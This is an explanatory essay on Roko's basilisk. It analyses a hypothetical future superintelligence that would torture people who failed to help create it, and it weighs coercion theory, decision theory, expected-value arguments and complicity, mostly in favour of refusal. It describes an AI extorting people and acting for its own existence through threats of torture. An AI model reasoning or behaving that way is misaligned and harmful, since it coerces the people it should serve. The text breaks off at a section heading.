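# Refusing a Powerful Agent That Threatens Future Harm Unless You Help Build It

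## The threat, the demand and the choice

A person comes to believe that a powerful agent may one day exist, and that it would harm anyone who knew of it in advance and did not help to build it. The person has had no contact with the agent, but the belief alone seems to carry a demand to contribute money, labour or influence to building it, under threat of harm. The person can comply by giving that help or refuse by withholding it. Refusing does not require retaliating against the agent or anyone working on it.

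The best-known case of this kind is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which the agent is a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because hearing the argument would endanger people if it worked. Most people who discussed the argument at the time rejected it. The choice it describes still has much in common with more ordinary ones, such as whether to pay a kidnapper or help with a crime under threat of death.

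### Roko's post

A user named Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog whose members often wrote about advanced AI and decision theory, the study of rules for choosing among actions given one's beliefs and aims. The blog's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means human goals, followed in a way that leaves room for moral progress. Roko worried that this well-meaning AI might have precommitted to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a response, so that others can take it into account.

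In this argument, an AI that will do enormous good wants to exist sooner, since every delay postpones the good. It cannot influence the past directly, but people alive today can think about what it would do, and they may give more if they expect punishment for holding back. LessWrong's own account of the affair illustrates this with Alice, who lives first, and Bob, an AI who comes later. Bob is programmed to treat Alice well if she left him a large sum of money and badly if she did not. Alice knows the program exactly, so she knows how he will treat her, although he does not exist yet and has never spoken to her. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they had the best chance of modelling its reasoning.

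Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way. He called the punishment unjust in an "oh-so-very utilitarian" way, because an agent that cares only about total welfare may hurt a few people badly if enough others gain. One commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's research institute than to bring it money. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side, and that the institute should change the AI's design so that it could not use negative incentives on people who work to reduce existential risk.

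Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion and banned the topic from the site for several years. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some repaired variant might work and thought no one would benefit from reading about it. The ban drew far more attention to the idea than the post had.

It also left the retelling to outsiders. Much of the later coverage relied on the website RationalWiki, whose editors thought that Roko had meant to promote Yudkowsky's AI programme. Roko had described a benevolent AI with one terrible policy, but in 2014 the magazine Slate wrote of the temptation to bow down to an "evil machine overlord".

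This change came partly from misreading, but there is also an argument for it. Yudkowsky denied that an AI willing to torture and extort could count as friendly, since both go against common human values. He also said that he had immediately generalised Roko's scenario to a whole class of variants, in which the benevolent goal was a red herring. He seems right about the incentive, since any agent that could achieve its aims better by existing sooner has the same reason to want early help, whatever those aims are.

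The case has two versions. In the benevolent version, the agent would do great good apart from the punishments, while in the malign version it would do great harm once it existed. A person facing the benevolent agent might have good reason to help even without the threat, and refusing might deprive the world of some good. Giving in to the malign agent is much harder to defend, because the person helps bring about a disaster for everyone else in the hope of personal safety.

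### Threats, offers and warnings

Most recent philosophy on the subject starts from an essay of 1969 by Robert Nozick, "Coercion". Nozick took an existing definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it case by case. In the result, a threatener coerces a target into not doing something when all of these hold:

1. The threatener threatens to bring about some consequence if the target does it, and knows that this is a threat.
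2. The consequence makes the act substantially less attractive to the target.
3. Part of the threatener's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes the act less attractive.
4. The target does not do the act.
5. Part of the target's reason is to avoid the consequence, or to make it less likely.
6. The target knows about the threat.
7. Acting and then suffering the consequence would leave the target worse off than not acting.

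In the basilisk case, the "act" is withholding help. Under the fourth condition, a target who refuses has faced only attempted coercion. Some philosophers find that odd, since the threatener has behaved the same way whether or not the target refuses. "Threat" is a more useful word than "coercion" for a question about whether to refuse, because it applies whether or not the target gives in, and it also covers bluffs. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to think the threatener would carry it out after a refusal.

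The word "threat" needs explaining because threats and offers have the same form, "I will do this if and only if you do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick therefore compared the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The proposal is a threat if the branch the recipient likes less is worse than that baseline, and an offer if it is not. For a mugger's victim, the worse branch is keeping her wallet and getting hurt. People normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, so this is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, the worse branch is paying nothing and getting no holiday. That is what would normally happen, so this is an offer.

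Some proposals, like Bob's to Alice, combine a reward for one choice with a penalty for the other. Under the baseline test, such a proposal is a threat, because the choice Alice likes less leaves her worse off than if Bob had left her alone.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick saw that the two can differ. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, since the slave loses nothing by declining, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion became the standard work, ignored preferences and asked whether the proposer would make the recipient worse off than the recipient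 ought to be, which usually depends on whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights.

One basilisk case closely resembles the slave case. Suppose a malign agent would torture everyone alive except the people who had helped to build it. Under both Nozick's rule and Wertheimer's, its proposal is a threat. That is more sensible than classing the exemption as a generous offer, which it would look like if the agent's arrival were certain, because a target could then expect torture anyway.

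Another of Nozick's cases shows how a warning differs from a threat. An employer announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, gives four versions of the case. An employer who would rather stay open, but commits to closing to frighten the workers, makes a threat. So does an employer who does not care either way and chooses closure for its effect on the vote. An employer who would rather close than run a unionised business, and tells the workers only to inform them, gives a warning. The disputed version is the one in which the employer would close anyway but makes the announcement in the hope of swaying the vote.

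Nozick's third condition suggests an answer to the disputed case, since it concerns the reason for the harmful act and not the reason for mentioning it. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail may be trying to scare him into working. But the teacher does not fail students to scare them, and the student would fail even if nobody had told him. Critics can reply that an announcement designed to change someone's behaviour is already a form of pressure, and perhaps it is. But the decision to refuse should depend on the reason for the act. If an agent would do something anyway, for reasons of its own, then news of it is a warning and not a threat, however frightening, and a person gains nothing by ignoring it on principle.

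The punishment is still a threat even if the threatener tries to obscure this distinction by becoming, or building, an agent that enjoys punishing people who refuse. The new agent would want the punishment for its own sake, but the threatener chose that desire to influence the target.

### Extortion

Some threats are permissible. A coach may threaten to make late players run laps, and a car buyer may threaten to go to another dealer. Extortion means demanding something under threat of a harm that the threatener has no right to inflict. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, gives the example of a supervisor who wants an employee to hand in his reports by the end of the day. She may threaten to fire him if he doesn't, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. The demand is the same and the permissible threat is the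 more harmful one, so the difference must be in what she has a right to do. White concludes that if an act would be wrong in itself, threatening it to get one's way presumptively wrongs the target.

A threat can also be wrong when the threatened act is permissible. For example, it can be permissible to reveal a person's secret but wrong to demand money for keeping it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about why. The basilisk does not raise this puzzle, because nobody has a right to torture people for failing to donate.

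A mugger who threatens violence to get a wallet is committing extortion, because the mugger has no right to use violence.

A tax penalty is a threat by Nozick's condition about reasons, because the state fines evaders, who would otherwise keep the money, in order to make evasion less attractive. Whether it is also extortion depends on whether the state has a right to fine people. Most of us accept that it does, though some anarchists disagree. Wertheimer's approach fits this case poorly because it ties coercion to wrongdoing, and law enforcement seems to be justified coercion. It is easier to call any such pressure a threat, and to call it extortion only when whoever applies it has no right to do so.

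A lender who will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying is giving a warning. The lender takes the house mainly to recover its money, and would do so even if the borrower were immune to all pressure. The borrower also agreed to the arrangement. Someone who stopped paying the mortgage on the principle of never giving in to threats would lose the house. Real lenders don't always fit this description. A lender that repossessed at a loss to keep its other borrowers paying would be making a threat to that extent, though still a rightful one.

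The basilisk's threat is extortion, because the punishment is torture and its only use to the agent is to get people to help. A defender of the benevolent version could say that people already had a duty to help, so the agent, like a tax collector, demands no more than they owe. White allows that it may matter if a threat pushes someone to do what they were already obliged to do. But the comparison with tax supports only the demand, not the penalty, because even if people have a duty to give to a good cause, that duty doesn't give anyone the right to torture those who neglect it.

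White also argues that threats of this sort are wrong because they shift responsibility illegitimately. The threatener ought not to inflict the harm whatever the target does, but by making it depend on the target's choice, the threatener gives the target the job of preventing it. A person who refuses the basilisk may then feel responsible for the torture that follows. On White's view, that feeling comes from the illegitimate transfer, because the duty not to torture was always the basilisk's.

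### How the case can vary

Versions of the case also differ in who would suffer. In the simplest, it is the person threatened. But a superintelligence might arrive long after that person's death, so in many versions it tortures a copy of their mind instead. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a hostile online essay, describes the reasoning that a perfect copy would in effect be the same person, so making one amounts to bringing the dead person back. This view of personal identity is disputed, and anyone who rejects it has much less reason to fear the agent for their own sake. They still have a moral reason to fear it, because the copy would suffer whether or not it was the same person.

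The agent might also punish other people, such as the target's children or strangers. Self-interest then has little bearing on the choice. Someone who would accept torture rather than serve a tyrant has to decide whether to let others be tortured. If refusing still counts as courage in that case, it is a different kind.

It also matters whether anyone delivers the threat. Someone facing a mugger can look for signs of a bluff, try to bargain or shout for help, and the mugger will find out whether the demand has worked. The basilisk does not exist yet and sends no message. Its threat is acausal, meaning that nobody ever delivers it and it works only because the target reasons about what the threatener would do. It fits the usual definitions badly, because White's standard threatener tells the target what will happen and Nozick's target knows that someone has made a threat. Nobody has yet made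 the basilisk's threat. Alice has Bob's exact program, whereas a real person can only guess what some future machine might want. This is one of several reasons Yudkowsky thinks the threat fails. Evidence about kidnappers and muggers therefore applies directly to threats that people deliver, but only by analogy to the basilisk.

### What the target has to decide

"Should the person comply?" can be a question about self-interest, morality or policy, and the answers may differ. The question of self-interest is what would be best for the target, which depends on how likely the agent is, how bad the punishment would be and whether complying would bring safety. Comparisons with Pascal's wager on the existence of God concern this question. The moral question also includes the agent's effect on everyone else and how far fear excuses a person who helps. The policy question is how things would go if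 this person, or people in general, always answered such threats in the same way.

Paying a ransom may be a family's best chance of getting a hostage back, and few people would blame them for it. Yet if every family paid, kidnapping would become more profitable. All of this can be true at once, so an argument about self-interest cannot settle what is right, and a good case for a policy of refusing does not show that a particular refusal will turn out well for the person who makes it.

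How closely a single choice is tied to a policy depends partly on one's decision theory, and a simple game shows how decision theories disagree. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players are exact copies of each other, so they are bound to choose alike.

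Causal decision theory is the rule of judging an act only by its effects. A player who follows it defects, because her choice cannot affect the copy's choice and defecting pays more whatever the copy does. The copy defects too, so each player gets $1.

Functional decision theory is the rule of choosing the best output for one's decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure runs or where someone predicts it. A player who follows it cooperates because the copy runs the same procedure and will reach the same answer, so both players get $10.

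A follower of causal decision theory who is threatened considers only what refusing would cause from now on. A follower of functional decision theory also considers how the threatener predicted her answer, because a threatener who foresaw a refusal might never have made the threat. That seems to favour refusing. But the same reasoning could help the threatener, since an agent able to keep a promise when it no longer benefits from doing so might also carry out a threat when it no longer benefits. Roko's argument relied on this possibility, using timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky from which functional decision theory developed. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would see that punishing Alice could not change her past choice, and Alice, reading his program, would know that he would not punish her.

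## Whether self-interest favours complying

In December 1958 a woman passed a note to a bank teller in New York, demanding money and threatening to throw acid in his face. A glass of colourless liquid stood on the ledge in front of him. He gave her $3,420 in a bag. She dropped the bag outside the bank and ran away when somebody tried to hand it back.

In a March 1959 lecture, published in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg treated extortion as a game with two moves for each side. The target can comply or refuse, and the threatener can punish or not. A purely self-interested target's choice depends on how bad each outcome would be and how likely the punishment is.

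Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* assigns numbers to the teller's losses. He loses 20 if he complies. If he refuses, he loses nothing if the woman backs down and 100 if she throws the acid. If the chance of acid after a refusal is p, his average loss from refusing is 100p, which equals 20 when p is one in five. He does better to hand over the money if p is above that level and to refuse if it is below. Ellsberg called this level the critical risk.

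The numbers measure how much the outcomes matter to the teller, and they need not correspond to amounts of money. Saying the acid is five times as bad as complying means he would be indifferent between complying and taking a one-in-five risk of the acid.

Casselman's version assumes that complying brings safety. It may not, since a robber can take the money and throw the acid anyway. So let c be the cost of complying and H the cost of the punishment. Let p be the chance of punishment after refusing and q the chance after complying. Refusing then costs pH on average and complying costs c + qH, so complying is better only if

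p − q > c/H.

Complying is in the target's interest only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than c/H. If the loss from complying (c) is 10 and the loss from punishment (H) is 1,000, that threshold is 1 percentage point. Suppose that refusing carries a 3% risk of punishment and complying would cut it to 2.5%. The expected loss is 30 from refusing and 35 from complying, so the target should refuse, even though the threat is quite likely to be real by the standards of this subject.

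The threatener wants the target to believe that the risk is above the critical level. Ellsberg noted that this is hard because carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too. He listed four ways to make a threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something that one would lose by backing down, leaving the target unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. The target cannot see the basilisk do any of these things and has to imagine its resolve.

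But a large enough punishment can make up for a low probability. With c still at 10, raising H to 100,000 lowers the threshold to 1 in 10,000, and raising it to 10 million lowers it to one in a million. As H grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero. A basilisk could supposedly torture someone for longer than any human torturer could, so even a very sceptical target may seem to have reason to comply.

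A higher c favours refusing. Roko's agent wanted all of a person's disposable income, far more than a token donation. The loss can also exceed the amount demanded. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, notes that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than that if it leads others to make threats. Still, any finite c looks small beside a punishment that can grow without limit.

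### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument of this form is Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because the sacrifice is finite and the gain if God exists is infinite. With an infinite stake, c/H is zero, so any improvement in one's chances, however slight, justifies the sacrifice. The version about hell closely resembles the basilisk, since both involve a powerful being that can punish people after they have died. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a study of the thought experiment as implicit religion, traces the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments and notes that it is an odd idea to find in a community that sets rationality against religion.

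Pascal's mugging works the same way with finite stakes. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007. In one of his examples, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. Nick Bostrom's 2009 version uses an offer instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises to repay Pascal double if he hands over his wallet. Pascal doubts the promise, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until Pascal gives in at 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. For any probability above zero, the mugger can name a reward that makes the deal look worthwhile.

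Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, partly because the next mugger can take his money in the same way. Identifying the faulty step in his reasoning is harder, and the proposed fixes differ in how much they help someone who fears the basilisk.

One repair puts a limit on how bad any outcome can be. If no outcome can be worse than losing a million units of well-being, then a demand that would take away 10 is never worth meeting for a reduction in risk of less than 1 in 100,000. A limit fits how people live, since someone who gave infinite weight to being tortured would never leave the house if staying in made torture slightly less likely. But it also implies that beyond some point extra suffering hardly counts, so that a million years of torture is barely worse than a thousand, which many people find hard to believe. And even with the limit, a target who thinks that complying would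 cut the risk by a full percentage point could still have reason to comply.

Another repair is to treat very small probabilities as zero. People do this with everyday risks, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and small risks add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk every day for thirty years has ignored a total risk of about 1%. Again, this repair only helps people who already think the basilisk is extremely unlikely.

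A better reply to the mugger is that bigger claims deserve less belief. If the stranger doubles the number of victims, he has given no new evidence, and the chance that he can affect so many people may fall by more than half. The economist Robin Hanson suggested assigning a lower probability to any hypothesis that gives one person unusual power over huge numbers of others. Yudkowsky objected that such a rule could make us reject a theory that gave us this power even when the evidence for it was overwhelming. A simpler part of the idea is useful for the basilisk: imagining a worse torture is easy, and it is not evidence that anyone will inflict it. A frightened person who keeps raising H while holding the probability fixed is making the threat seem stronger without new evidence.

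People who worry about such threats also have reason to distrust their own reasoning. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon says that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar. Explanations rarely settle the worry, because the person finds another edge case. Raemon suggests that many of these people are in an anxiety spiral that has little to do with the original question, and guesses that depression or anxiety that warrants medical help is relevant in over 30% of the cases that last more than a month. It is hard for the person affected to tell whether anxiety is driving their reasoning.

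This doesn't show that the feared argument is wrong. Self-distrust also helps little if it only makes the argument seem less likely to be sound. Suppose the argument implies that complying reduces the risk by 1%, and the target gives it a one in a thousand chance of being sound. The expected reduction in risk is still 1 in 100,000, which matters if H is large enough. But someone who doubts their grasp of the whole subject should also doubt that complying lowers the risk at all. Complying might raise the risk, and then a larger H is a stronger reason to refuse.

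### Rival agents

The traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people for worshipping another. The same goes for possible superintelligences. Suppose two might come to exist, A and B, and each would torture anyone who had helped the other. Helping A lowers the risk of torture by A but raises the risk of torture by B.

The benefit of complying depends on the net change in the risks from A and B. Suppose helping A cuts the risk of torture by A from 0.30% to 0.20% but raises the risk of torture by B from 0.20% to 0.29%. If the tortures are equally bad, the total risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the act of complying makes the target worse off by 10 units. A target who considered only A would think complying worthwhile for any torture worse than 10,000 units, but once B is counted, the torture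 has to be worse than 100,000 units. If the risk from B had risen to 0.31%, complying would have been a mistake however bad the torture was. If the punishments differ in severity, the target has to multiply each change in probability by the harm of that punishment and add the results.

More than two kinds of agent are possible. One participant in the LessWrong debate imagined an agent that punishes people for wasting time on such worries, and another that rewards them for it with unlimited ice cream. Nobody could satisfy every agent of this sort. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same target and try to outbid one another. It tentatively concludes that such auctions work badly for the extortionists, because giving in becomes so bad for the target that it may as well adopt a policy of never doing so.

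Some of the pull towards complying may come from a habit that Ellsberg described in an earlier paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). When people cannot judge the odds, many act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. This caution could lead someone to help the basilisk, but it favours neither choice once there are rivals, because the worst outcome of helping is then torture too.

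The objection fully works only if the risks cancel, and there is no obvious reason why they should. The 2026 LessWrong posts that defended the basilisk made this their main reply. An agent that punishes people for not helping it has a motive, because it wants to exist. An agent that punishes people for helping it would have to want not to exist, and people are unlikely to build such an agent. More people have also thought about the simple threat than about any variant, so the writer took it to be a natural focal point, an option that different minds would settle on without communicating. When others objected that humans know nothing about how superintelligences would reason, the writer replied that one can expect a strong chess program to value its queen above a pawn without being able to predict its moves.

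I think this reply defeats the weakest version of the objection, in which every threat has an equally likely opposite.

It does not deal with ordinary rivals. B only has to want to exist, and need not be a mirror image of A or have a strange wish not to exist. Helping A makes B less likely to exist, so B has the same motive to punish A's helpers that A has to punish those who don't help it. The argument from motive therefore supports both threats.

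The focal-point argument is also weak because, as was pointed out in the same discussion, an idea's fame among worried humans has very little effect on which superintelligence gets built. The chess comparison fails too, because people know the rules of chess and have watched many games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence decide whom to punish.

The defender also argued that the rivals might settle their differences and extort humanity as a group, since agents without human values would all gain if frightened people helped create one of them. That is possible, but these agents would differ from one another as much as they differ from us, and an agent that never comes to exist gains nothing from a competitor's success unless the two have somehow agreed to share. The demand would also become very vague. A target who knows only that some AI wants help does not know which project to help,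 and the wrong choice could make things worse. The posts therefore give a reason to think that the risks don't cancel exactly, but they don't establish which risk is greater, or by how much.

### The case for complying at 0.1%

The fullest recent argument that a rational person would comply appeared on LessWrong in April 2026. Readers voted it down to minus 8, but it is more careful than most arguments for complying.

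The post replaces Roko's benevolent AI with a broader basilisk: any future superintelligence that values its own existence and relies on the same threat to bring it about. It then argues against each of the usual objections: that the scenario is only Pascal's mugging, that the torture would waste resources, that rival or friendly AIs would get in the way, that advanced minds would share a norm against such conduct, that morality might be objective, and that humans cannot model a superintelligence. For example, it argues that the basilisk is much less remote than the mugger's magic powers, because people could build it on this planet within a few decades.

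Since no objection is decisive, the post treats the question as open. It then considers someone who has already thought about the basilisk in depth and cannot escape by deciding to ignore it. If this person carries on as normal and the basilisk turns out to be real, they will suffer torture on a scale that no human could inflict. If they speed up AI progress, their punishment might be milder. Someone who had put the probability at 0.1% and ignored it would conclude, under torture, that they had never really understood the risk. The post accepts that holding out may be morally right, but says that nobody has that much courage.

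The post's arithmetic is correct. If complying would leave someone 10 units worse off and cut their chance of torture by 0.1 percentage points, it is in their interest whenever the torture is worse than a loss of 10,000 units. Few people would deny that centuries of torture are at least a thousand times as bad as a serious sacrifice of money or career, so anyone who accepts the post's premises should accept that self-interest favours complying.

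The first problem with the premises is that 0.1% is the probability that the basilisk will exist, while the formula requires the amount by which complying would reduce the risk of torture. The two are equal only if the basilisk would certainly torture this person for refusing, would certainly spare them for helping, and has no rivals. If it would still torture half of its helpers, the reduction is at most 0.05 percentage points. Complying also makes the basilisk slightly more likely to exist, which endangers anyone it might not spare. Even according to the post, the only reward for complying is that the torture might be less severe.

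The 0.1% figure also has little support. In a related discussion, the defender said that complying would almost certainly reduce the chance of torture by more than 1 in 1,000. A sceptic put the reduction nearer to 1 in 10 billion, because several unlikely things would all have to happen: enough information about the person's brain would have to be on record, the agent would have to find the person worth simulating and then choose torture over other uses of the simulation, and no other powerful agent could step in. Neither estimate rests on data. If complying makes the person worse off by 10 units, it is in their interest on the first estimate if the torture is worse than 10,000 units, and on the second only if it is worse than 100 billion.

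The post argues that no objection is decisive, then concludes that the threat is probable enough to act on by putting the burden of proof on those who say the basilisk will not torture anyone. But objections can be strong together even if none is decisive alone. Suppose there are five independent objections, each with an 80% chance of being right, and any one of them would defeat the threat. The chance that all five fail is about 0.03%. The real objections are probably not independent, which would make the true figure higher, but finding a gap in each one does not show that the threat survives them all.

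How things would look under torture, when nothing would matter except making it stop, is a bad guide to choices made beforehand. Someone trapped in a burning car would give anything not to have gone out that day, but it was still reasonable to drive to work. If avoiding torture did matter more than everything else put together, the target would have to choose whichever option carried the lower total risk of torture, no matter what they gave up by complying. The whole case would then depend on whether complying raises or lowers that total risk, which the argument about rivals does not settle.

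The post also describes the choice as a prisoner's dilemma among the people threatened. If all of them refused, they might prevent the agent from existing, but each fears being the one who refuses while others build it. One reply was that the builders would first have to agree to make an AI that tortures people, when they could make some other kind, and that this is a strange thing to coordinate on. The fear makes sense only for someone who expects others to build the agent anyway. But in that case one person's help makes little difference to whether it exists, and the agent gets little in return for the threat. (Whether it would then bother to carry out the punishment is a separate problem.)

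### Who would suffer

These arguments assume that the person choosing would be the one to suffer. In the versions where the agent tortures a copy, whether that is true depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

On one view, a person survives only as long as a particular body or brain goes on living. A copy made centuries later would then be somebody else, even if it remembered the target's childhood, so its suffering would give the target no more self-interested reason to comply than a stranger's would.

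On another view, someone remains the same person through continuity of memory, character and intentions. A perfect copy would have all of these, so the target could expect to wake up in the agent's power. The view has some appeal, since most of us would care more about losing all our memories than about having our cells replaced. It runs into difficulty when there is more than one copy. If the agent makes a thousand, they are different people, since one may be in pain while another is not. They cannot all be the target, and nothing makes one of them the real one. A defender can answer that it is rational to care about each copy as one cares about one's own future, even without strict identity. The argument for complying would then survive, and could get stronger, because there would be more suffering to count.

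Even that answer requires a good copy. An agent working from old emails and photographs might produce someone who resembles the target only about as closely as an actor playing them would. The 2026 post also includes simulations of roughly average human minds thinking similar thoughts, and whole classes of people in similar positions. Almost no theory of personal identity implies that these would be the target. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* says that it shouldn't be a big deal if a character in a simulation has your name.

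Someone unsure whether the copy's suffering would count as their own can multiply the punishment by the probability that it would. At 10%, a punishment of 1,000 counts as 100. If complying means a loss of 10, it then has to reduce the risk of punishment by 10 percentage points instead of 1. This weakens the case for complying but does not remove it, because a punishment ten times larger would bring the threshold back to 1 point.

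### Whether one is already the copy

Another argument does not depend on whether a copy of the target would be the same person as the target. If the agent makes copies that think exactly what the target is thinking now, the target may already be one of those copies, and so may be the one at risk.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another forum post, works this out with probabilities. It asks whether one should do everything possible to create an observer who is asking this same question and who will suffer horribly for answering no. Under one hypothesis, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 asks this question. Under the other, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulations of observers asking it, so almost everybody asks it. The post uses Bostrom's principle that one should reason as if one were a random observer from the set of all observers.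 Asking the question is then strong evidence for the second hypothesis, because it is about 10,000 times more likely under that hypothesis.

An absurd hypothesis can remain improbable even after strong evidence for it. If the second hypothesis began with a probability of 1 in a billion, evidence that made it 10,000 times more likely would raise it to about 1 in 100,000. That probability is small, but it could still affect the decision because the threatened harm is torture.

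The post raises the concern that this method would favour any hypothesis on which most observers have exactly my thoughts, and so might lead to solipsism. Its author later mentions a different way of reasoning, on which each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is me. The fact that I exist and am asking the question is then no evidence for one hypothesis over another. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, so the factor of 10,000 is in dispute.

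Even if the method is right, it has the same problem with rival hypotheses. Under a third hypothesis, the universe is full of simulations of people asking this question, and the simulators punish those who answer yes. The observation is just as likely under this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's probability rises by the same factor of 10,000. The calculation can therefore make simulated torture more probable without making it clearer which answer leads to it. One possible reply is that the post's hypothesis explains why anyone would make the simulations, since the makers feared punishment for refusing. But the chain of simulations has to start with somebody who was not in one, so that person's fear was groundless.

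*Is acausal extortion possible?* describes a version in which an alien makes a huge number of simulations so that its target cannot tell whether they are in one. The post adds that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, every possible outcome happens somewhere, including this one. That is not enough to justify giving in, because an alien that punishes people for giving in would also exist somewhere, and the target would still need to know which kind is more common. A reply to the post argues that people do not even know whether other possible worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them, and that anyone who gives in at this stage is giving in to their own imagination.

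## Whether helping to build the agent makes one complicit

The calculation so far has counted only the target's own suffering. Even if complying made the target perfectly safe, the basilisk would still torture people who had refused, and the target's help would have made the basilisk more likely to exist.

That is the basis of the main moral argument for refusing:

1. If the agent exists, it will gravely wrong many people.
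2. Helping to build it makes it more likely to exist.
3. It is wrong to expose many other people to a grave harm in order to spare oneself a comparable harm.
4. So the target should refuse.

On this argument, a person who complies is complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to someone else's wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to another's wrong, so someone who donates to the project without knowing whether the money will make a difference can still be complicit. They also treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how close the contribution is to the wrong, how reversible it is and how often it is made. An engineer who spends ten years on the agent's code is more complicit than someone who once sent the project twenty dollars.

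Being complicit is not the same as deserving blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book on the subject, gives their formula for blame as

(R × B × C) + (R × S),

where R is how responsible the person is, B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of the contribution and S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money under threat is complicit in the robbery, but R is zero, so the teller deserves no blame. Someone who helps the basilisk out of terror does not share its purpose, so S is zero too, and terror may also lower R. But people need excuses only for things they should not have done, so an excuse for complying would not show that complying was right. The formula also multiplies B by C, and torture on this scale is so bad that even a tiny contribution could count for a lot.

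### Counting the victims

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 1% chance of torturing each person who refuses to help. Suppose also that a billion people refuse, that one person's help would raise the agent's chance of existing by one in a million, and that the agent never tortures anyone who helped.

A person who refuses faces a 0.1% risk of torture (a 10% chance that the agent will exist times a 1% chance that it will torture a given refuser), and complying removes that risk. But if the agent exists, it will torture about 10 million of the billion refusers, so help that raises its chance of existing by one in a million adds ten victims on average. Complying prevents 0.001 victims on average, so the expected harm it adds for others is 10,000 times the harm the helper avoids.

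More generally, let p be the chance that the agent exists, r the chance that it tortures a given refuser if it exists, N the number of other refusers and d the amount by which one person's help raises p. Complying spares the target a risk of p × r and adds d × N × r expected victims. The harm to others is larger when dNr is greater than pr, which means when

d > p/N.

The chance of punishment, r, cancels out. In the example, p/N is one in ten billion, so the harm to others is larger even if one person's help matters far less than in the example.

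The severity of the torture also cancels, because the other refusers would suffer the same torture as the target. In the self-interested calculation, by contrast, a terrible enough punishment could make up for almost any improbability.

Most people care more about their own suffering than about a stranger's, and some of this partiality seems morally permissible. If the target gives their own suffering w times as much weight as a stranger's, the threshold rises to wp/N. With a weight of 1,000, the threshold is one in ten million, which is still below the one in a million that the target's help contributes. Complying would be better only if the target gave their own torture more than 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's.

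How much extra weight a person may give their own interests depends on what they are doing. Most of us think a person may refuse to give up their life to save five strangers, but far fewer think a person may kill five strangers to survive. Helping to build the agent seems closer to killing, since the helper contributes to the cause of the harm. People do impose small risks on strangers for their own convenience when they drive, but drivers impose similar risks on one another and nearly everyone benefits from the roads, whereas the other refusers gain nothing from the target's escape.

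The most doubtful number in the example is the billion refusers. Roko's agent would punish only people who knew about it and didn't help build it, and the number who have ever taken the idea seriously may be in the thousands. With 10,000 refusers and everything else unchanged, complying would lower the expected number of victims by a thousandth by sparing the target, and raise it by only a ten-thousandth among the other refusers. Complying would then lead to fewer expected victims of the punishment than refusing.

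A target who doesn't know how much their help matters can make a rough check by comparing the number of helpers with the number of refusers. If K helpers together account for the agent's whole chance p of existing, each contributes p/K on average, which is above p/N whenever refusers outnumber helpers. The one-in-a-million figure is the average contribution per helper when 100,000 helpers account for a 10% chance.

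In the malign version, the agent also harms people who never heard of it. Suppose it would kill all eight billion people alive. One person's help would add 8,000 expected deaths, however few people had knowingly refused. The severity of the torture no longer cancels out of the comparison, because most victims would be killed rather than tortured. For complying to be the better choice, the target would have to regard their own torture as more than eight million times as bad as one death. Somebody terrified enough might say that it is, but then the torture of any other refuser would matter just as much, and the comparison between helpers and refusers would become relevant again.

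### When one person's help seems too small to matter

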